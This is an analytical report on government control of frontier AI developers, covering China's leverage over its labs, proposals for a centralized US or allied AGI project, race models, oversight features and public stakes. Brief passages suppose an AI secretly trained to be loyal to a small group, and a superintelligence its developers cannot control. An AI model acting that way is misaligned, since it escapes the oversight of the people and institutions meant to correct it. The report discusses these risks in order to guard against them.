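Computing power has become an important part of state control. China's government has encouraged large state-owned companies to build data centers, and its latest five-year plan covers buying and leasing computing services, evaluating models and coordinating computing resources nationally. A laboratory that needs more chips than it can buy has a strong reason to cooperate with whoever allocates them. American export controls probably increase this dependence by making chips scarcer.

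Beijing also has reasons not to take over the companies, which compete for engineers who could work elsewhere. A company that had to wait for official approval might lose its best people and fall behind. A 2025 law reaffirmed private firms' role in the economy, and official plans promise better pay and easier movement between companies and research institutes. The Cairo Review relied heavily on such documents, which are better evidence of what the government wants than of how it treats a company that disobeys.

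American AI models already run inside classified systems, while The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories were deeply involved in their country's military industry. But a Chinese company would have little chance of refusing certain military uses and then suing the defense ministry, as Anthropic did in the United States. The Chinese government expects private laboratories to follow its priorities and keeps final authority over military AI.

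China might take formal control if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if a war over Taiwan threatened the supply of chips. Even then, officials would probably begin with stricter licensing, closer party supervision and guaranteed government access, according to The Cairo Review. China and the United States may also misread each other's measures. Chinese analysts have taken the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and the engineers inside the NSA as proof that American laboratories serve the state, while many Americans assume that Chinese laboratories are already effectively nationalized. These beliefs give each government another reason to increase its control over its own companies.

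## Proposals for a single government-led AI project

The controls Washington used in 2026 left several American companies competing to build better models. Some people expect or want the government to replace that competition with a single project that it directs. They are usually thinking ahead to AGI, or to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would vastly exceed human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks.

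### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government-led project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence or protect it from foreign spies. He thought AI developers, cloud providers and the government would form something like a joint venture, probably through defense contracts, and the leading researchers would move to a secure site. He did not expect officials to seize the companies. His main reason for expecting a government project was military. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his view that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

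In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted officials to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Department to give the AI supply chain its highest priority rating. The program would have relied heavily on contractors, as the Manhattan Project did.

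### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield thought a purely American project would alarm other countries and waste the help allies could give. He proposed a US-led partnership with allied democracies and with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and OpenAI. One of his models was the F-35 fighter program, in which the United States leads and its allies share the costs and some of the work. He admitted that the program is notorious for delays and overruns.

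The partnership would start with a pilot. Members would commit in advance to buy the next generation of AI chips, build a computing cluster in the United States and train one frontier model there. If the pilot succeeded, they would invest in larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield ranked this plan against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria, with 1 as the best rank.

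| Criterion | Meaning | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves and spies cannot take the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys the model until tests show it will not cause a catastrophe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | The project avoids races that encourage shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
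| Peaceful | The project does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | The owner is unlikely to use AI against people's rights or against democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | The project could realistically happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are Belfield's own judgments, and they do not show how large the differences are. The allied plan ranks first on five criteria but last on feasibility, so its advantages may never matter. Its ranks add up to 10, while those of the private and national projects each add up to 16. Between those two, a reader most worried about theft would prefer the national project, and one most worried about war or abuse of power would prefer the private one.

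The allies would have less formal power than Intelsat's members had. Belfield expected the US government to make the decisions and merely inform or consult everyone else, although a dissatisfied ally could leave. Threatening to leave would give the Netherlands some influence because it makes essential chipmaking machines, but it would give less to Japan or South Korea, which depend on American military protection.

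Sharing costs was one of Belfield's main reasons for including allies. He thought a training run might use 10^29 operations by 2030 and need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He also warned that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, a thousandth of his 2030 figure. But Anthropic's large spending commitments suggest that staying at the frontier is still very expensive, even when a single training run is not.

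### What the Genesis Mission has become

The US government has a national AI program, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads it, says the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. In an interview described in GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE’s Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The department also calls the AI it uses "Super Intelligence", which makes the mission sound more like an AGI project than it is.

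By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The number of projects reached 297 in October, when the Department of Energy announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Under two of these awards, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed simulation of its experimental fusion device, and the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. These projects apply AI to particular scientific problems and do not try to build a frontier general-purpose model.

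AI companies supply much of the Genesis Mission's technology. In October, 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The companies still own their models, compete with each other, and can train new models without the mission's permission. The mission is therefore a large customer and partner of the AI industry rather than a single government project.

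The Genesis Mission could make a single government-led AI project easier to start. The Department of Energy is connecting its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one platform, which a later president could use for frontier training. In June the department agreed a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Darío Gil, the official in charge, told Axios that the mission needed more research money from Congress and its own law to survive political changes. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Gil rejected claims that his office was diverting funds from other research to the mission.

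### Centralizing without buying the companies

Buying the leading AI companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them for less would bring years of lawsuits. The government could get a similar result by controlling the resources the companies need. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the Defense Production Act might allow this. The Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and gives the president some control over the distribution of materials, services and facilities.

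The government might first give one developer, or a joint venture of several, a contract to build AGI. It could then order chipmakers and cloud companies to serve that project first. If the project took enough of the supply of chips and computing power, other developers could no longer train frontier models. Their shareholders would still own them, and they could keep selling their existing models, but they would have to join the project or fall behind. Under Belfield's partnership, manufacturers would similarly sell the best chips to the project first and perhaps, for a time, to nobody else.

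Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows so much, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield read its main power more narrowly, as requiring suppliers to fill government orders first. Under that reading, companies would keep the chips they already own. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. About 32,000 of them could complete 10^26 operations in three months, and the largest companies own many more. Officials would therefore need control over existing data centers as well as new chips to stop outside projects quickly.

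Contracts alone would be much weaker. The Pentagon cut off Anthropic in 2026, but losing that business did not stop the company from competing.

### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones by their effects on racing, concentration of power and information security. Competing companies have a reason to hurry and neglect safety. A merger would remove most of that pressure within the West, and a single project could also slow down without risking an antitrust lawsuit. But Forethought says the gain might be modest. Regulation could restrain competing companies too, and competition has some safety benefits, because rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and try to win customers who prefer a safer product.

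The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could increase the American lead, which would leave more time to slow development later. But a central project might lose that lead through bureaucracy or because fewer independent groups were trying new ideas. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause when its systems became dangerous.

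Forethought was more confident that one project would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would not need to sell its best models to keep customers. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. A small group might use their exclusive access to the AI to seize power, or secretly train it to be loyal to them.

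Officials could reduce this danger by limiting the project's work to basic training and safety tests, and letting many companies adapt and sell the resulting models. They could also restrict its political spending or require outside audits. Forethought doubted that these limits would last, because a government can change its own rules, whereas a company that stops serving its customers loses them. It had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

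A single project would be easier to guard in some ways, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money for each and direct help from the intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more attractive target, and foreign spies might start attacking it earlier. According to Belfield, strong protection would mean intrusive vetting for staff, limits on their foreign travel, no personal devices at work and small, windowless offices. Some researchers would leave, which could slow the work.

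Forethought concluded that it is "very unclear" whether centralizing AI development would be good or bad. Its best guess was that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It also thought the quality of either arrangement would matter more than the number of projects.

Critics replied that Forethought had underestimated the security problem. A foreign government needs to steal only one copy of an advanced model, so several projects are only as secure as the weakest. More projects also mean more people who could leak secrets or spy. If each of five equally advanced projects had an independent 10 percent chance of having its model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5). A single project could attract enough extra attacks to triple its risk to 30 percent and still be safer than the five together.

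This calculation exaggerates the difference if the projects share software or suppliers, because a single flaw could then expose all of them. Forethought's defenders also answered that the government might be able to protect two to five projects well enough, even if one would be safer. The critics are probably right that a single project would be safer, but how much safer depends on how well the government could protect several. Strict security at a single project can also fail, as it did when Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets the Manhattan Project's bomb design.

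Critics also objected that each additional project is one more that could build an AI nobody can control, even if the others build safe ones. Forethought had put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent and had not calculated how that risk compares with the risk of dictatorship. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still prefer a single project.

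### A model of the race

How much the number of projects matters depends partly on how competition changes the care that each one takes. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, n teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the team down:

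- Team's score = c − s
- Chance of disaster = 1 − s, using the safety level of the team with the highest score

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e measures hostility. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level, and one of them considers cutting it slightly. Each unit of safety it gives up raises its chance of winning by 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and those victories are now less safe. The gain and loss balance when e × s/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses:

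s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1

The table shows the results when μ is 1.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

With two fully hostile teams at a safety level of 0.5, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). If one team cuts its safety level to 0.4, it wins 59.5 percent of the time, but its payoff falls to 0.238. Raising the level to 0.6 also lowers its payoff, to 0.243. With five teams at 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 0.1, and a team that cuts its level to 0.4 raises its payoff to 0.12. The others have the same incentive, so the teams have reason to keep cutting until all of them reach 0.2.

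Halving hostility in this formula has the same effect as halving the number of teams. Five companies that shared the profits from AGI might therefore be as careful as a much smaller number of bitter rivals. A merger could raise the risk if it increased hostility. For example, six mildly hostile companies in two countries, with e at 0.3, would have a 44 percent chance of disaster. If they merged into two national projects that each considered defeat as bad as a disaster, the chance would rise to 50 percent.

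More information can also make the race more dangerous. If each fully hostile team knows its own capability but not the others', the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Weak teams cut safety to stay in the race, which pressures strong teams.

Several of the model's assumptions make competition look worse than it may be. In the model, safety work always slows a team down, but research that makes an AI system more reliable can also make it easier to sell. The model also has no bargaining between teams and no regulator to set a minimum safety level. Other assumptions make competition look better. The race ends with one winner, so a careless team that comes second does no harm. In reality, developers are often only months apart, and any of them could cause a disaster.

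The model supports the claim that rivalry can reduce caution, but it cannot predict how careful a government monopoly would be. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would gain nothing from cutting corners. Real organizations have other reasons to hurry. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb, and the Atomic Energy Commission approved the Detroit reactor to help a program it wanted to succeed.

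### Safety features and who could enforce them

Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether the United States should have a single project. She interviewed experts and recommended seven safety features in case it creates one:

- **Reporting:** Technical staff would have to tell the leaders about dangerous abilities, and could raise objections without fear of punishment.
- **Pauses:** Staff and leaders could both stop the work in an emergency, and each new stage would need evidence that it was safe to continue.
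- **Board:** Technical experts would have legal power to approve or refuse major steps, such as training a new model.
- **Audit:** Internal auditors and a separate team of risk analysts would check the people managing the risks.
- **Geopolitics:** A special division would follow rival projects and prepare for a stolen model, a military threat or an attempt to seize power.
- **Verification:** Engineers would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, perhaps through features in the chips.
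- **Automated research:** The board would limit how much authority AI systems had over the development of their successors.

Staff would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed any ability on a set list. They would also report each time the project's effective computing power, which includes improvements in algorithms, grew by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI tested its models after every doubling, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. Staff would have to report abilities well below the level that required a pause, so that leaders had time to react.

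For urgent warnings, she suggested copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also proposed a separate channel for staff who disagreed with the project's leaders, with a representative who would argue their case and keep their names secret.

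Fast warnings help only if someone is willing and able to act on them. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted Congress to give the board binding authority. This would be an improvement on the AEC's reactor safety committee, whose advice the commissioners could reject. But a president who could replace the board's members might still get the desired answer. Congress could protect board members' terms in law, cut the project's budget or demand testimony. It would need legislators and staff who had access to the project's secrets and were less committed to its success than the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was to nuclear power.

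Courts could enforce the board's legal powers, but only if someone with the right to sue knew of a violation. Employees would be the most likely to notice one, so protecting whistleblowers would be essential. In an allied project, partner governments could also threaten to withdraw their money or equipment. All these checks would weaken if the project built an AI powerful enough that its leaders no longer needed money, staff or allies.

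### Could a national race defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman accepted two assumptions behind the case for racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) to show what follows from them. The first is that ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what ASI could do. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project succeeded.

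Secrecy would not remove the risk of a Chinese attack, because such a large project would be hard to hide. Espionage might make an attack less likely by letting China keep up, but the United States would lose the lead it was racing for. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war if China did not understand the stakes, but then there would be little reason to race. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but this would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

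An American victory would bring two more dangers. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for such a decisive lead would make control harder. If they kept control, a few officials or executives would have overwhelming power over their own country, and the United States could lose the democracy it was trying to protect from China.

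Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrated it with these payoffs:

- Both countries hold back: 10 each
- One races alone: 2 for the country that races and 0 for the other
- Both race: 1 each

A country that expects its rival to race should race too, because racing would then be worth 1 and holding back 0. If it expects the rival to hold back, it should do the same, because holding back would be worth 10 and racing 2. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is greater than one ninth, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore thought that even far from perfect inspections and satellite monitoring could support an agreement.

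The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. A government that valued this at 9 would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent confident that its rival would too. If it valued racing alone at more than 10, it would race whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The best reply to the argument is that a leader who believes that American engineers can control ASI, and that American institutions would survive it, may rationally consider victory much better than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman show that such a leader should also expect China to react violently, which makes a safe victory less likely, but they do not show that the leader is wrong about the engineering.

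Checking compliance with an agreement may also have become harder. Katzke and Futerman expected an ASI project to need enormous data centers that satellites could identify, but acknowledged that better algorithms would make this method less effective. Recent Claude models have modest computing needs, so inspectors might struggle to distinguish a forbidden project from ordinary commercial work. An agreement between governments would also have to bind private companies, which could reach ASI without any national project.

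### An open program like Apollo

The government could also lead a project without copying the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Under an Apollo-style program, Congress would publicly approve a goal and a yearly budget, and a civilian agency would hire contractors to do the work. The goal could be to build an AI system that outside experts have shown to be controllable, rather than to build AGI before China. The agency would keep the model's weights and dangerous technical details secret, but publish its spending, safety rules and major test results.

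Such a program could be very large. At its peak, Apollo cost about 0.4 percent of U.S. economic output, which would be roughly $120 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion is about 4 percent of that amount.

Apollo was also a race, but NASA paused crewed flights for more than 20 months to redesign the spacecraft after a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967. Senators questioned NASA's leaders in public and learned of an internal review that had strongly criticized the main contractor. Openness made the failure impossible to hide and helped outsiders find out why it had happened, although it did not prevent the fire.

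An AI program would be harder to run on the Apollo model. Experts do not agree on what would prove that a very capable AI is controllable, while everyone could see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon. Publishing too much could also help other countries build a dangerous system, whereas a Soviet Moon landing would mainly have hurt American pride. But a public budget and known sites would make it easier for China to see what the United States was building. This might reduce the fear of a surprise breakthrough, a fear that Katzke and Futerman thought could start a war.

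## Proposals for regulated, partly public and publicly owned AI developers

A single government-led project would put officials in charge of frontier AI. Other proposals would leave the work to companies, or to public laboratories that resemble them, but change their legal duties, shareholders or owner. Some of these plans assume that frontier AI will end up with very few suppliers anyway.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

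A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than several firms could. The usual cause is a large upfront fixed cost combined with a low cost for each extra customer. AI developers have both. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and answering one more question takes little computing power.

If each developer spends F on creating a model and c on each unit of service, then n developers that together supply Q units spend:

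Total cost = n × F + c × Q

Suppose that creating a frontier model costs $10 billion a year and that answering 1,000 requests costs $5. The table shows the average cost of 1,000 requests, including the cost of creating the models.

| Developers | Market of 2 trillion requests a year | Market of 20 trillion requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $5.50 |
| 2 | $15 | $6 |
| 5 | $30 | $7.50 |

With five developers instead of one, the service costs three times as much in the smaller market but only 36 percent more in the larger one. Growth in demand therefore weakens the case for a monopoly, unless the cost of creating a model grows just as fast. If that cost also rose tenfold, the figures for the larger market would go back up to $10, $15 and $30.

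An unregulated monopolist would charge more than its costs. If it charged $20 in the smaller market, customers would be better off with two developers charging $15. Some of the five developers' extra spending is also useful because they try different methods, and one may find something the others missed.

*Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, a handout based on an interview with Berkeley law professor Tejas Narechania, presents his view that rising costs could push AI toward a natural monopoly or a natural oligopoly, a market that supports only a few firms. At the end of 2026 the market looks more like an oligopoly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all sell leading models, and the best open-weight model is only a few months behind. Followers may not have to spend as much as the leaders did. Sitaraman writes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the small Chinese firm DeepSeek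 surprised the American giants by matching or beating their models with a fraction of the resources.

Several firms can compete in a natural monopoly for years while investors cover their losses, so the number of competitors does not show whether a market is one. In the example, a developer that already has a model can serve 1,000 more requests for $5. Rivals have a reason to cut their prices toward $5, but at that price none of them would recover the $10 billion it spent. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that AI companies already have this problem, because the best models perform so similarly that prices stay low, and each model loses its value within months.

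Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 fits that account, but it was only about 3 percent of revenue, and the company was growing very fast. The evidence so far does not show that the market has room for only one developer. A law that created a monopoly now would remove competitors that customers are still paying.

### Equal access, separation and price limits

Utility-style rules can also apply to an industry with several large firms. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes AI as a stack of layers, including chips, cloud computing and models, and finds that several are highly concentrated. An earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), warned that this concentration could hamper innovation, harm users and threaten national security. The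 case for utility rules is probably stronger for chips and cloud computing than for models, since some steps in chipmaking have only one supplier.

An equal-access duty would make a company serve similar customers on the same terms. Amazon sells computing power, invests in Anthropic and builds its own models. The duty would require it to offer other developers the same chips at the same prices. It could also protect businesses that build products on someone else's model. In 2025 Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding start-up.

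Equal access could conflict with safety. A strict equal-access rule would have prohibited Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, so the law would need an exception for dangerous models. A regulator would then have to judge whether a company was refusing a customer because the danger was real or because it wanted to protect its own business. The FCC had the same difficulty with AT&T's ban on other companies' telephone equipment.

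Separating business lines would stop one company from owning several layers of the AI industry, from chips to finished products. Amazon might have to choose between selling computing power and building models, and Google might have to spin off Google DeepMind. Separation would remove a cloud company's reason to favor its own models. Its effect on safety is uncertain, because a separate Google DeepMind could no longer rely on advertising income, which can fund long-term research but can also fund a faster race with other developers.

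Limits on prices or profits would matter most if the market shrank to one or two developers. A cap on profits might reduce the pressure to race, because a company would lose less by coming second. Under rate-of-return regulation, which paid for Bell Labs, a developer could also charge its customers for safety research. But the same regulation would reward it for building more data centers than it needed. Regulators would struggle to keep up, since a model can be obsolete within months and the FCC took decades to open a full investigation of AT&T's rates.

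None of these rules alone would let a regulator stop a hazardous model, and a regulator with that power would also need staff who could test the model.

### Bostrom's publicly traded developer

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI development with private companies but let investors from around the world own them. He presents the plan as an alternative to a Manhattan Project and says governments could adopt it much sooner than a treaty. In one version, a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp, would sell its shares on a stock exchange. Foreign governments, including those of rivals such as China, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. In another version, several such companies would compete. Bostrom takes no position on which version is better.

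The US government would still regulate AGI Corp. It could vet staff, block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. In return it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make the promise credible, the company could put some of its data centers abroad. It could also give a group of countries cryptographic keys and program the data centers to run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval. If at least four of nine countries had to approve, stopping the data centers would take six countries withholding approval.

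Bostrom argues mainly that property law already exists and that powerful people have reasons to defend it. An official or business leader who owned shares would lose money if the government seized the company. A rival country that owned shares would profit from American success, so it might have less reason to race or sabotage the project.

Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer to the world than nationalization, because an American national project would exclude everyone but the 4.2 percent of the world's population who are American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If every American had an equal share in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042). He estimates that the coefficient for the world's existing stock ownership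 is between 0.90 and 0.92.

The difference is small, and it assumes that people would own AGI shares in the same pattern as other shares. It is also a poor guide to control, because Bostrom would allow shares with different voting rights. In his illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each, and special shares, which could go to founders and other key parties, have 1,000 each. If 1 percent of the shares were special, their holders would have 91 percent of the votes (1,000 out of 1,099). Bostrom would ideally spread the votes widely too, but in this case that would depend on who received the special 1 percent.

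Bostrom answers several objections. One is that poor people could buy few shares. He replies that they would have even less influence over an American national project, and that charities or governments could invest for them. Another is that China might keep its own AI program however many shares it owned, because the United States could refuse to sell it the finished product. Bostrom accepts this and claims only that owning shares would make China somewhat less eager to race. The order against Fable 5 showed that the risk of being refused access is real, since a foreign shareholder would have lost access to the model along with everyone else.

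Bostrom's plan also creates a conflict between protecting investors and protecting the public. He wants influential people to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation, but the same people might oppose an expensive pause. He replies that shareholders have interests beyond profit, since AGI would affect the rest of their lives. This gives them a good reason to avoid a catastrophe they consider likely, but a weaker one if they think the danger is small or expect other people to suffer most of the harm.

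According to Schneier and Sanders, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026. This moved the industry closer to Bostrom's plan, but the government's actions against Anthropic, and proposals to take part of the companies' stock, went against the assurances he wanted.

### Shares for the government

President Trump told reporters in early June that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes, through which "the American public essentially becomes a partner" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Later that month, Hale reported that Trump was still exploring the idea (*'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). Trump did not specify the size of the stakes or whether they would carry voting rights.

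The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported on 2 July that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026), Altman proposed that each leading AI company give 5 percent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that the shares would be donated to a public wealth fund, at no cost to taxpayers, and that OpenAI had discussed the plan with officials for more than a year. No agreement had become public by early December.

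Senator Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business so that the tax applied only to it. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares but could never sell them. Bloomberg reported that the government would also have equal representation on each company's board of directors. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress, and it has not become law.

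Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay each American $1,000 a year at first (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). The bill would allow yearly spending of 5 percent of the fund's value. That is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people, so the payments would leave little for the housing, education and health care that the fund is also supposed to support.

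The fund could not sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Other shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive equal dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies are not yet profitable.

OpenAI's offer would produce far less. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the 5 percent stake it offered would be worth $50 billion. Spending 5 percent of that annually would give each American about $7 a year.

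### Profits without votes, and votes without profits

Sanders wanted both to share the money and to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. The government can legally do either without the other. Nonvoting shares would bring in money without any say over research. In 2025 the government did the opposite at US Steel, taking a "golden share" that pays no dividends but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

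| Stake | Share of the company | Power over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Intel (2025) | 9.9 percent, plus rights to buy more | The government votes with the board in most cases |
| US Steel (2025) | None | Veto over certain decisions |
| OpenAI's reported offer | Up to 5 percent | Not public |
| Sanders's bill | 50 percent | Voting shares and half the seats on the board |

If one fund held a 50% voting stake in every leading developer, it could press them all to slow down together. Private companies can't easily coordinate this themselves, partly because antitrust law makes them nervous about agreeing to it, but Congress could exempt the fund from that law. The president would choose the fund's board, though, so a president with a cooperative Senate could gain influence over every major AI company.

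### When the regulator owns shares

Government shares also create a conflict of interest. Suppose a safety test leads officials to consider delaying a $1 trillion company's model, and the delay would reduce the company's value by 10 percent. A government with 5 percent of the shares would lose $5 billion, and one with 50 percent would lose $50 billion. The Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate created a similar conflict, although its interest in approving reactors was mainly political.

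Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government, as an owner, would want to make sure the companies never failed. Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing them out, but a later Congress could do so with other money. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that even OpenAI's smaller offer raises questions about regulatory conflicts.

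The best reply is that the government already has a financial interest in these companies through the 21 percent federal tax on corporate profits, and this did not stop officials from withdrawing Fable 5. A small, nonvoting stake might therefore change little. But unlike tax revenue, shares have a price that is public every day, and Trump regularly boasts about the rise in Intel's. The government can also own shares in one company and not in its competitor, which gives it a reason to treat the two differently. Altman's idea of equal stakes in every leading developer would reduce that incentive, although officials would still have an interest in protecting the industry as a whole.

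The government could also pressure an AI company into giving it shares, as its Intel deal suggests. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) cites documents from a shareholder lawsuit showing that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to the board papers, refusing would have consequences, and the board should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration. Intel depended on federal grants that Congress had not meant to exchange for shares. The Commerce Department also licenses chip exports and sent the letter that withdrew Fable 5, so an AI company would have good reason to fear refusing a similar request.

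The US government may next take a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. Primack reported on 2 December that Trump had publicly mused about doing so, and that senior officials wanted the comments taken seriously. A stake would give the government a direct financial interest in approving Nvidia's exports, including sales to China that it might otherwise block for security reasons.

Outsiders would find it hard to check whether shareholdings had influenced such a decision. By 1 December the government held stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, found that no agency publishes an official list. Congress could require one. It could also give the shares to an independent fund and forbid its managers from discussing the companies with safety regulators.

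### National laboratories from failed companies

Full public ownership would remove private shareholders. Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors give up on them. They doubt that either company can make a lasting profit, partly because both compete with free Chinese models. But they think many people benefit from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and that the companies' scientists and engineers are worth keeping together.

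One proposal would divide each AI company in two. The research and product teams would become national laboratories under congressional oversight. The data centers would become something like public water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff, and researchers would earn salaries in line with those in the civil service. The laboratories would carry no advertising, train only on properly licensed data, and aim to make AI useful rather than to build AGI.

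If the government waited for AI companies to fail, it would avoid the cost of buying successful ones, but the laboratories would still be expensive to run. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, more than four times the $200 billion that Congress spends on all research and development in a year. The commitments cover several years, and a bankruptcy court could release the company from some of them. Even so, a public laboratory would need either a very large budget or much more modest aims.

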